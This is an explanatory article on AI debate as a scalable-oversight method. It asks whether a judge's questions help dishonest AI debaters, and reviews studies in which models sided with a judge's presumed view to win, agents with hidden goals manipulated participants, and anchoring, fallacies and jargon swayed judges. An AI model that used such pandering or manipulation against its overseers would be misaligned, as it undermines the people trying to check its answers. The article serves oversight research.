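# How debaters can exploit a judge's questions in AI debate

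## How a judge takes part in a debate

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is correct. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. In their version, the judge only reads and decides. Later experimenters let the judge speak during the debate, usually to ask questions, and it is unclear which debater gains more from this.

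### Why a weaker judge might be enough

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Raters who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will reward answers that merely sound right. The difficulty grows with autonomous AI agents, whose full output even an expert would struggle to judge directly, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines as the question of whether a limited overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources.

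Irving and colleagues proposed having a second system, as capable as the first, find faults in the first system's answers. In their holiday example, one agent, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the judge doesn't know whether somewhere better exists. The other agent, Bob, suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents search for and compare destinations so that the judge doesn't have to, and the exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess and the losing agent cannot rebut.

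A mathematical example shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some number so enormous that no judge could count them. She must also state the count for each half of the range, and if her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Bob points to the false half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, this takes about n splits. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation (roughly, computation that stays feasible as problems grow) can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, those solvable with a feasible amount of memory. The same judge checking one system's answers unaided can settle only problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to check.

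That theorem is about ideal debaters and a mechanical judge. With real ones, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a system trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose anything else. Irving and colleagues think the claim has to be tested by experiment, and they worry that people may simply believe what they want to hear. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from later the same year, left open whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call it judge hacking when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases. The worry has also become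 more practical, since developers of the method have begun to train models with it. In the training runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player solves a problem, a second criticises the solution, and the first replies before a judge rules.

### Debate, consultancy and the judge's voice

In Irving and colleagues' game, the two agents pick their own answers and may even pick the same one. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, so that exactly one debater has the correct one. That debater is called truthful and the other dishonest, whatever either of them believes. Either debater can misread the evidence or quote it accurately.

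In a static debate, the judge reads the finished transcript and then decides. In an interactive debate, the judge can also speak between rounds, for example to ask for clarification or demand evidence on a point.

Debate is usually compared with a third arrangement, consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of RLHF, in which one knowledgeable system talks to one person who cannot check what it says. Because there is no opponent, the judge can get at evidence the consultant would rather leave out only by asking questions.

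Irving and colleagues had already distinguished refuting from questioning when they compared debate with amplification, a proposal in which a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones for an AI system to answer. They wrote that debate assumes lying is harder than arguing against a lie, whereas amplification in its basic form assumes lying is harder than questioning a lie. Consultancy depends wholly on the second assumption. Interactive debate keeps the opponent but also depends partly on the second assumption, and the objections to questioning concern that dependence.

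### Two experiments with a hidden story

To test this with present-day people and models, experimenters have to withhold information from the judge. Michael and colleagues did so using QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They let the debaters, but not the judge, read science-fiction short stories averaging about 28,000 characters. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge helps the judge very little. Most readers given 45 seconds with the story got the questions wrong, while every reader given unlimited time got them right. Each question comes with four answers, and the experimenters kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

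Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In some sessions GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, replaced the human debaters, but the judge was always human.

The judge begins a session by stating a credence, the probability they give each answer at that point, along with any first thoughts. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. A debater has 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which can be verified quotes, passages that the system has checked word for word against the story. The judge also has 750 characters to ask questions, describe how the argument looks so far, or tell a debater what still needs proving. With every comment, the judge gives an updated credence, which both debaters see, and chooses whether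 to continue or stop. The designers let the judge see the two speeches only once both are in, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay could reveal who it is.

Judges compete on a leaderboard, by average score. Their pay is hourly and does not depend on it. The score for one session is

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05t$$

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Take a judge who continues twice and stops at 90 per cent for answer A. If A is correct, the score is log₂(0.9) − 0.10, about −0.25. If B is correct, p is only 0.1 and the score drops to about −3.42. (A judge who stops at 50 per cent before anyone has argued gets −1.) Would a third continuation have been worth it? Leaving aside the penalty, a judge whose 90 per cent is accurate can expect 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × (−3.32), or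 −0.47. At an accurate 92 per cent the figure is −0.40. So a gain of two percentage points already repays the 0.05 that another round costs, and Michael and colleagues set the penalty at that level so that judges would go on until they were very confident or fairly sure that nothing more would come of it.

Because the scoring rule is logarithmic, a judge who believes 70 per cent will score worse on average by submitting any other final credence. Michael and colleagues add that judges have no reason to misreport in earlier rounds either. The formula doesn't fully support this, because it scores only the last credence. A judge who thought that displaying a false credence would draw out better evidence could do so without penalty. The debaters' own score is the logarithm of the probability the judge finally gives to their answer, with no penalty for length, so they can use each change in the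 displayed credence to track how they are doing.

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters make mistakes too. They asked judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Judges can decide for themselves whether to punish a lie or an evasive answer.

The other experiment, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), keeps the QuALITY stories and the verified quotes, and uses large language models (LLMs) for all the debaters. In the main trials with human judges, the debater is GPT-4-Turbo, which writes sixteen candidate arguments for each turn. A model standing in for a judge, with no access to the story, then picks the most persuasive one. Each argument has a limit of 150 words. Both debaters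 write at the same time, for three rounds, and nobody can shorten or extend the debate.

Khan and colleagues ran this debate in both forms. In the static one, the human judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict. In the interactive one, the judge may also add a statement to the transcript after each of the first two rounds, and both debaters can read it. An appendix to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* explains that debates have three rounds because debaters need a second to criticise each other and a third to defend themselves, and that a fixed length keeps judges from stopping too soon. The same pool of 21 judges worked in both forms, so Khan and colleagues could compare judge accuracy (the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer) with and without questions. Michael and colleagues could not make this comparison because all their sessions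 were interactive.

Both forms remain in use. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, let human judges question either debater in each round of three-round debates about COVID-19. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran only static debates.

### Asking, showing a credence, and stopping

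"Interaction" covers three separate powers, and the experiments hand them out in different combinations.

| Design | Can the judge ask? | Do debaters see a credence? | What ends the exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | No | No | A turn limit, or a debater giving up |
| Michael and colleagues | Yes, every round | Yes, every round | The judge's decision |
| Khan and colleagues, static | No | No | Three rounds |
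| Khan and colleagues, interactive | Yes, after rounds one and two | Not part of the protocol | Three rounds |
| Carro and colleagues | No | No; judges record one beforehand and debaters never learn it | Three turns each |

The effects of these powers are easy to confuse. In Michael and colleagues' design, a debater reads the judge's comment and number together, so either could be the reason the debater then changes course. Likewise, a judge worn down by a very long session had the power to end it. Khan and colleagues' interactive debates come closer to isolating the effect of questions, though a judge can still state an opinion in words.

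### The case for letting the judge speak, and the case against

In the first pilots run by Michael and colleagues, the judge gave no input, and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters could not tell whether they had answered a point to the judge's satisfaction, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Judges had basic misunderstandings that nobody corrected. The debates often ended too early because the truthful debater, who had read the story and knew the answer, overestimated how convincing the argument was to someone who had not read it.

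The researchers were the participants in these informal trials, which produced no accuracy figures. The remedy also changed two things at once, letting the judge speak and decide when to stop. Still, the faults are plausible, and a single question from the judge could fix the first two.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web article accompanying the paper, describes a game in which two people who can see a photograph argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who cannot see it. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed and consistent lie is hard. Those liars were human, and a language model may be able to invent such lies much more easily.

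Among the benefits of interaction, Michael and colleagues list that it "improves the debaters' understanding of the judges' beliefs". The critic of questioning starts from exactly the same fact. Set out in full, the critic's argument has five premises:

1. **Questions reveal leanings.** A leaning is the answer a judge currently favours, together with the doubts and standards that could change the verdict. A judge who asks for proof of one particular point has told both debaters which point might decide the case.
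2. **Debaters tailor their arguments to those leanings.** Tailoring means choosing arguments to fit what the speaker knows of this judge. It can be harmless, as when a teacher adapts an explanation to a pupil. It becomes pandering when the speaker plays to the leaning at the expense of what the speaker knows or believes to be true.
3. **Evasions go unpunished.** An evasion appears to respond to a question but withholds what the judge asked for. A question puts pressure on a liar only if the judge notices the dodge and holds it against the debater.
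4. **Long exchanges make judges worse.** Questions invite replies, replies invite further questions, and the judge has to keep all of it in mind.
5. **These costs outweigh what questions gain, and they fall mainly on the truthful side.** The truthful debater reads the same questions and can use them to clear up the judge's confusion, so the first two premises count against neither side by themselves. For the argument to succeed, the dishonest debater must get more out of the judge's questions than the truthful debater and the judge do between them.

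## What a judge's questions give away

The critic's first premise, that questions reveal leanings, is hard to deny when put so broadly. But a judge has several different things to give away, and a liar can do more with some of them than with others. A debater would like to know:

- which answer is ahead
- which doubt will decide the verdict
- what proof would settle that doubt
- how close the judge is to stopping.

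### What each signal carries

In one of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge revealed all but the last of these to both debaters in two short messages. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A argued, correctly, that he wanted scapegoats, and debater B that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put B at 70 per cent because A's evidence hadn't mentioned arms. A round later, the judge put A at 60 per cent. The judge told B that one passage, which B had quoted only in part, was "rly all that matters in terms of ev", and told A that A would win if Pashkov was trying to frame the Cubans in that conversation.

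The debaters could not have worked most of this out from the judge's credence. It shows who is ahead and, when it moves, roughly how the judge received the last pair of speeches, but not which sentence changed it.

| Signal | Which answer is ahead | Decisive doubt | Sufficient proof | Nearness to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated credence | Yes, exactly, if honest | Only a hint, when it moves | No | Loosely |
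| Wording of a question | Sometimes | Usually | Often, if the judge names the evidence wanted | Sometimes |
| Choice of whom to ask | A weak hint | Whose case has the gap | No | No |
| Silence | Very little | The judge may have accepted a point, or missed it | No | A weak hint |

A judge's decision to stop is the hardest of the four signals to interpret. Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, continuing becomes pointless only when the judge is almost certain. Even if another round were sure to reveal the right answer, a calibrated judge (one whose credences match how often they are right) at about 99.4 per cent would gain only enough to offset the 0.05 penalty for that round. Below that level, debaters have to guess whether the judge expects to learn anything more. The last credence they saw can also be a poor guide. In 8 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge switched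 answers and ended the debate in the same turn, so the debaters had last seen a credence favouring the answer the judge then rejected. With a fixed number of rounds, as in Khan and colleagues' design, everyone knows when the debate will end, so its ending reveals nothing about the judge's views.

A protocol may hide only some of this information from the debaters. For trials in which a language model asks the questions, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* gives a prompt that tells the model to question both debaters, so neither can infer anything from being singled out. The model reasons in a section the debaters never see. But the prompt suggests asking about whatever looks most suspicious, and a debater who receives such a question learns where the doubt lies.

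Some questions reveal almost nothing. In feedback sessions held by Michael and colleagues, participants compared strategies. One tip for judges facing a consultant was to ask for more of the text around a quote, perhaps at a spot picked at random from parts of the story not yet covered. A consultant can't learn much about the judge's doubts from a random request. Another tip, for both judges and debaters, was "Hide your frustration", so the participants were thinking about what they gave away beyond the content of their questions.

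### Judges who volunteer a leaning

Some of the evidence that judges announce their leanings comes from how Khan and colleagues cleaned their training data. They used 569 samples from Michael and colleagues' human debates to train GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to judge debates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* explains in an appendix that they removed the judge's final message because people would often write something like "I'm leaning towards A". Such remarks could have taught the model to copy the human's verdict instead of weighing the arguments.

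This evidence is incidental and weaker than it first looks. The appendix gives no count to support "often". In Michael and colleagues' protocol, the judge's last message comes with the decision, so neither debater can use a leaning stated there. Those debaters could also already see the judge's credence every round. Still, the remarks show that people slip into reporting a verdict in a text box meant for questions, and the Pashkov judge did so with two rounds left.

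Khan and colleagues' interactive debates provide better evidence because they didn't display the judge's credence. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcripts that the human judges had seen. Its confidence matched its accuracy better on the interactive debates, and they think this is likely because the model could read what the human judge had written. If they're right, a reader can learn something about a judge's view from the messages alone. Deleting the messages and running the model again would test this conjecture.

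### Counting questions at the US Supreme Court

Legal scholars have far more data on the questions judges ask in court. At the US Supreme Court, a lawyer for each side usually gets half an hour to argue before nine justices, who interrupt constantly. The petitioner appeals a lower court's ruling, and the respondent defends it. In *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2010) compared computer counts of the questions to each side with the outcomes of 2,952 cases from the 1979 to 2007 terms.

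Petitioners won 62 per cent of the cases overall. They won 71 per cent when the justices asked them fewer questions than they asked the respondent, and 53 per cent when the justices asked them more. The pattern held in a regression that controlled for the term, the subject of the case and whether the federal government was a party. When both sides got the same number of questions, the petitioner won about 63 per cent of the time. If the respondent got the average 56 questions and the petitioner got 81, the petitioner's estimated chance of winning fell to 52 per cent, and at 125 questions it fell to 33 per cent.

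Epstein and colleagues summarise smaller studies with similar results. Chief Justice John Roberts examined 28 cases and found that the losing side had faced more questions in 24. Sarah Shullman analysed ten arguments and found that the winners got fewer and less hostile questions, so the content of the questions seems to matter as well as the number.

The number of questions each side gets is less useful for predicting a verdict than the headline result suggests. The percentages imply that petitioners got fewer questions in about half the cases, so always predicting a loss for the side asked more questions would have been right about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for always predicting a win for the petitioner. The count improves a forecast that already accounts for the petitioner's advantage, but it is a poor predictor by itself. In an AI debate with randomly assigned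 answers, neither debater starts with such an advantage, so even a weak signal might be worth having.

Question counts are also less informative in close cases. When petitioners won 9–0, the justices had asked them an average of 51 questions and the respondents 59, but when petitioners won 5–4, both sides averaged 57.5. For the 2004 to 2007 terms, when transcripts identified the speaker, Epstein and colleagues could also test each justice separately. Most tended to vote against the side they questioned more. The exception among the regular questioners was Anthony Kennedy, the swing vote and presumably the justice lawyers most wanted to read. His questions did not predict his vote. Live forecasting has the same difficulty. Chicago-Kent College of Law (2015) published predictions based on question counts, and on one Monday in March the forecaster called both of the day's cases difficult to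 predict.

Whether any of this carries over to AI debate depends on why the pattern exists. Epstein and colleagues offer several explanations. A justice who gets an unsatisfactory answer asks a follow-up, so a weak case attracts questions. A justice who leans against one side after reading the written arguments may test whether that side's case is as weak as it looks. Both explanations could apply to a lone judge reading the arguments of two AI systems. But justices also use questions to persuade one another, by exposing the weak points of the side they oppose, and a lone judge has no colleagues to persuade. The court counts also cover whole hearings, which average more than a hundred questions, while a debater in Khan and colleagues' design sees at most two messages from the judge. The court data make it plausible that a judge's choice of whom to question reveals a leaning, but they don't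 show that a debater could detect it in time to use it.

### Does the judge have to show an honest credence?

A displayed credence gives away the score only if it is honest, and Michael and colleagues' proof that honesty pays covers only the last turn. Write q for the probabilities the judge really believes and p for the ones the judge reports. If the debate ends there, reporting p instead of q lowers the judge's expected score by

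$$\sum_\omega q_\omega \log_2 \frac{q_\omega}{p_\omega}$$

where ω runs over the two answers. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when the report is honest. A judge who believes 70 per cent and reports 50 per cent on the last turn gives up about 0.12 points. The turn penalty cancels out, since either report would come after the same number of rounds.

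That loss of 0.12 does not occur in earlier rounds. The proof also compares two reports of one fixed belief. But the debaters read an interim number before they write, so a different number may lead to different speeches and quotes, and a different final belief.

The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Suppose a calibrated judge gives answer A 70 per cent.

- **Stopping now.** The expected score is 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or −0.88.
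- **Showing 50 per cent and continuing.** Suppose the apparent tie prompts the debaters to produce a telling passage. With probability 2/3 it moves the judge to 95 per cent for A, and with probability 1/3 to 20 per cent. (These average out at 70 per cent, as they must if the judge is calibrated.) The judge then reports honestly and stops. The expected score is −0.43, or −0.48 after the 0.05 for the extra round.
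- **Showing 70 per cent and continuing.** Suppose the debaters now produce something less telling, which moves the judge to 80 or 60 per cent with equal chance. The expected score is −0.85, or −0.90 after the penalty, slightly worse than stopping.

The scores leave out penalties from earlier rounds, which are the same in all three cases. Here the false tie scores 0.40 points more than stopping. That gain depends entirely on the assumption that the false tie will produce a telling passage that an honest 70 per cent would not.

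That assumption may well be wrong. A debater's score rises as the judge moves towards their answer, so an ideal debater would offer the best available evidence whatever the number is. Human debaters might relax when ahead, but a false tie could lead the truthful debater to waste a speech proving a point the judge has already accepted.

Michael and colleagues' judges showed no clear sign of bluffing. Using credences from every turn, the researchers found that judges in human debates were underconfident below 90 per cent, meaning they were right more often than they expected to be, going by their stated credences. Deliberate understatement would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary caution. In human consultancies, where judges had at least as much reason to bluff, they were overconfident. The displayed credences were therefore probably sincere, though the scoring rule did not guarantee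 it.

### The truthful debater needs the information too

The judge who complained that A's evidence didn't mention arms had misread it. A had quoted a report that police found "a cache of small arms" when they arrested two Cuban agents. Because the judge stated the complaint openly, A could point to those words, and the judge apologised in the next message. The judge's credence in A rose from 30 to 60 per cent in that round. Other evidence arrived at the same time, so the correction doesn't account for the whole rise, but without the judge's message A couldn't have known a correction was needed.

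Mistakes of this sort are common. Michael and colleagues sorted the causes of wrong verdicts in their human debates and found that the judge had missed a clear argument from the truthful debater in 38 per cent of cases, and had misread or misinterpreted the question in 17 per cent. (A wrong verdict could have several causes, and there were only about two dozen.) These judges could comment every round and still made these mistakes. But a truthful debater can correct a misunderstanding only if it shows, and a judge who keeps quiet to avoid tipping off the liar also hides misunderstandings from the truthful debater.

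Some of the four kinds of information are more useful than others for correcting a misreading. The truthful debater has to know what the judge doubts and what would resolve that doubt, but knowing this helps the dishonest debater choose what to say just as much. Knowing who is ahead matters less. A could have answered the complaint about the missing arms without being told that B stood at 70 per cent.

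## Tailoring arguments to the judge

Once a judge reveals a doubt, either debater can choose arguments to fit it, and the critic's second premise is that debaters do. This is a problem only if the tailoring is dishonest and wins verdicts, and experimenters have mostly studied those two conditions separately.

### Adaptation, pandering and sycophancy

In one invented example, a judge must decide why a pilot in a story abandons a colony. The correct answer is that she fled in fear, and the wrong one is that she left for money. After the opening statements, the judge writes that fear seems unlikely because she has been brave in every quote so far.

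The truthful debater might answer with a passage in which the pilot, fearless in the air, panics underground. This is adaptation, because it clears up the judge's confusion and the debater could say the same thing to a judge with any opinion. The dishonest debater has read that passage too, but might reply that the judge is right about the pilot's courage and that someone so brave could only have left for money. This is pandering, because the debater endorses a belief they know to be false so they can build an argument on it.

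Sycophancy is the equivalent of this tailoring in ordinary chat. For example, a chatbot says that the pilot fled in fear, the user objects that she obviously left for money, and the chatbot agrees. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that people who rate a model's answers may favour agreement with their own views, and that training on those ratings can then encourage sycophancy. A debater with an assigned answer can't switch to the judge's answer as a chatbot can, so when the judge leans the other way, the debater has to find another of the judge's beliefs and argue from that. Like consultancy, chat also lacks an opponent with a reason to expose the flattery.

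A transcript alone often can't show whether a debater is pandering. Suppose the dishonest debater accurately quotes a real passage about the pilot's debts. It might have picked that quote for any judge. To call it pandering, an observer would have to know what the debater believes and what it would have said to a different judge.

### Models that choose the judge's side

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the views of four language models and then let each model choose which side to defend.

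The researchers started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Fifty were contentious matters of opinion. The researchers asked each question five times to o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, and took each model's most frequent answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

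For each remaining question, they wrote a judge persona that clashed with the model's view. If a model had put duty above retribution, for example, they described the judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. As a control, they asked again without describing the judge.

The models rarely abandoned their original view without a persona, but all four switched to the judge's presumed side far more often when given one. The increase was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001 on McNemar's test, which compares paired answers to the same questions). Expecting an opponent had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

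This is good evidence that models will put a judge's approval ahead of their own stated view when told to win. It's weaker evidence about what happens after a judge asks a question. The models had a full description of the judge's character, whereas a debater has to infer the judge's leaning from a line or two of text. The models could also choose their side, and choosing the easier side in a debating game isn't necessarily lying.

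The measure of belief also has limits. Carro and colleagues call their own method relatively weak, since a model may give the same answer five times without having a real belief. And because the questions have no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether switching sides would lead a judge to a wrong answer.

### Winning, believing and sounding good

The models then debated one another before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The debaters' instructions still described the judge's persona, but the researchers gave Haiku no persona and told it to be objective. A debater told that the judge was vindictive might therefore have tailored its case to a leaning Haiku hadn't been given, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether pandering works on a judge who has that leaning.

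All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, in both consultancy and debate, which seems to count against the critic. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they're right, a model that abandons its own view to please the judge becomes less persuasive.

The apparent advantage of sincerity may instead be an advantage of agreeing with the judge, as the critic fears. In debates where both sides wrote at once, Haiku judged each question 24 times, with the debaters swapping sides, and on average it chose the same side 84.5 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues suspect that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial part. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found this kind of bias using 27,756 persuasive arguments. Model judges scored a bare assertion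 that matched their training higher than a well-made argument against it, even when told to assess only the rhetoric. If Haiku and the debaters had absorbed similar moral views in training, a model defending its own belief was usually defending Haiku's too. Questions on which the debater and the judge disagree would help to separate the two explanations.

The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view on the same question. GPT-5-chat was not told who wrote the arguments or what the writer believed. It more often preferred the arguments against the writer's view for their relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 on each). Those arguments also tended to be slightly more aggressive towards the opponent. GPT-5-chat's preference is harder to explain, because the debaters won more often when they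 argued for their own view.

Shared beliefs can't explain this, because a judge biased towards its own training should have preferred the sincere arguments. Carro and colleagues cite research finding that lying takes people mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this applies to AI systems. The difference may instead arise because Haiku read whole debates, including the opponent's replies, while GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments. An argument full of examples can look impressive on its own but still give an opponent plenty to attack. Showing GPT-5-chat each argument with its reply would test this explanation.

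### How much a personal profile adds

A debater may be willing to tailor its arguments to the judge but gain little from it. Outside debate, several teams have tested whether tailoring helps by giving a model information about the person it is trying to persuade, and their results conflict.

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) recruited 120 people to make decisions with the help of an AI agent. The four scenarios were hiring a candidate, choosing a business plan to pitch to a board, investing in a fund and granting a coding assistant access to files. In two of the four, chosen at random for each participant, the agent had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. In one of those two, it also had the participant's scores on a personality questionnaire and their answers about chatbots, programming and investing. A second model warned half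 the participants about manipulation. Among the other half, the agent with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 per cent of the time.

Having the profile changed the agent's success rate by −0.2 percentage points for file access, +3.7 for investment, −18.8 for hiring and +20.1 for the board pitch. None of these differences is statistically significant. Each scenario had only about 30 conversations with a manipulative agent per condition, so a gap of 20 points can easily arise by chance. The four differences average about +1 point, with a margin of error of around 13 points either way if the conversations count as independent. The profile could therefore have helped meaningfully, hurt meaningfully or had no effect.

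Wachowiak and colleagues also ran a much larger simulation, in which language models played the people being persuaded. Across 9,408 conversations and 14 scenarios, the profile again made no significant difference. When nobody warned the target, the adjusted success rate was 27.7 per cent without the profile and 29.7 per cent with it. The agent's success ranged from 24.5 to 50 per cent depending on the target's personality, but telling the agent which personality it faced hardly helped. Simulated targets are a rough guide at best, because the researchers found that no single model predicted people's decisions well.

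Their review of earlier work describes two studies in which personal information helped (Salvi and colleagues, 2025; Matz and colleagues, 2024) and one in which it did not (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024).

| Study | What the model knew | Format | More persuasive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, political orientation, moral values | Written messages | Yes |
| Salvi and colleagues | Sociodemographic details | Conversation | Yes |
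| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic and political data | Single political messages | No |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Personality, some knowledge and experience | Conversation | No significant difference |

Neither the format nor the type of information explains the disagreement, since studies on both sides used conversations, single messages, personality data and demographic data. The studies also differ in their models and topics, and the human trial in *LLM Wardens* was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

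The information used in these studies also differs from what a judge reveals in a debate. A personality score may suggest that someone is cautious, whereas a judge's question can reveal the exact fact the judge still needs to settle before reaching a verdict. In the *LLM Wardens* trial, the agent could read the participant's replies whether or not it had a profile. The comparison therefore shows what background information adds to a conversation, but not how much the agent gained from the conversation itself, which is closer to the critic's concern. A direct test would run the same debates with the judge's messages visible to one set of debaters and hidden from another.

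A debater can also influence a judge without knowing anything about them. Liu and colleagues generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's later speeches with one of four tricks: anchoring the judge on an early claim, using logical fallacies, adding jargon or making the speeches longer. Among 369 human judges, the tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval, 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards that side and none away from it, so an average attempt might have a smaller effect. The tricks were not tailored to individual judges, so a dishonest debater would keep some of its success even if the judge stayed silent.

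### Judges "misled by intuition"

The closest thing to a count of successful pandering comes from an analysis of wrong verdicts in human debates. Michael and colleagues tagged 29 per cent of these verdicts "misled by intuition", which they define as the dishonest debater playing to the judge's false intuition. The figure for consultancies was 24 per cent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* applies a tag with the same name to 5 per cent of the errors in debates.

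The percentages from Michael and colleagues represent very few cases, about seven of 154 debates and six of 96 consultancies. Judges therefore went wrong in this way in just under 5 per cent of debates and about 6 per cent of consultancies. The gap is wider if only sessions with a liar are counted. Every debate had a dishonest debater, but only about half the consultancies had a dishonest consultant, and judges went wrong in this way in roughly one in eight of those. We would expect this pattern if an opponent offers some protection, but a handful of cases can't show that it does.

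The tag also does not measure pandering. Each wrong answer was the most tempting one on offer, so almost any competent defence of it would appeal to an intuition that many readers share. A debater could make that appeal in an opening statement while knowing almost nothing about the judge. In 91 per cent of debates the judge's first credence was between 45 and 55 per cent, which gave debaters little to tailor their arguments to. Later in the debate, the same argument might be a response to the judge's comments or just a repetition of the original case.

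The tag also applies only to debates that the judge got wrong, so it doesn't count cases where the dishonest debater pandered and lost or the truthful debater pandered and won. Khan and colleagues' version measures pandering even less directly, because it covers judges who relied on mistaken intuitions or prior beliefs, whatever the debaters did. The fall from 29 to 5 per cent therefore doesn't show that pandering became rarer. To measure pandering, researchers would have to check in every debate, including those the judge got right, whether debaters changed their claims after learning what the judge thought.

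### When the opponent can tailor too

The main objection to the critic is that an opponent can answer pandering. If the dishonest debater flatters the judge's view that the pilot is brave, the truthful one can point this out and quote the passage in which the pilot panics. Tailoring arguments to the judge's doubt might even favour the debater whose answer the story supports.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of selecting arguments for their appeal to a judge. They ran a tournament with 20 debaters, made from four language models with varying amounts of selection and revision. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the more it gained from arguing for the correct answer rather than the wrong one. Debates between more persuasive models also led to more accurate verdicts. In consultancy, however, selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with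 the right one, and accuracy fell.

So pressure to win a judge's approval can make judges more accurate when there is an opponent and less accurate when there isn't. But the model that selected the arguments stood in for judges in general, so the result doesn't show whether an opponent can counter arguments tailored to doubts that one judge has just explained. The debaters also had verified quotes from a text the judge couldn't see. On a moral question like those in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a truthful debater would have no such text with which to correct the judge.

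A debater can expose an opponent's flattery only if they have a turn after it. In Khan and colleagues' interactive debates, each debater can tailor their final speech to the judge's second message, and neither can reply to the other's final speech. In Michael and colleagues' design, the judge can always ask for another round, but in 25 per cent of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after one.

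Speaking last, with no reply from the opponent, may matter a good deal. When Carro and colleagues had debaters speak in turn, Haiku favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. Human judges in the detective debates seemed to favour the first speaker, choosing the manipulated side 67 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 50 per cent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and in each one the same suspect's accuser always spoke first, so differences between the stories could affect that comparison.

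The judge also has to believe that they are being flattered. After giving their verdicts, participants in the study by Liu and colleagues answered questions about bias, and 88 of them, about 30 per cent of those who had seen a manipulated debate, correctly identified the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other participants. Spotting the trick may have made them discount it, or judges who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. The opponent's speeches in these debates were written for the original version, so no opponent mentioned the tricks. An opponent who did might reduce the 8.6-point effect, but this experiment didn't test that.

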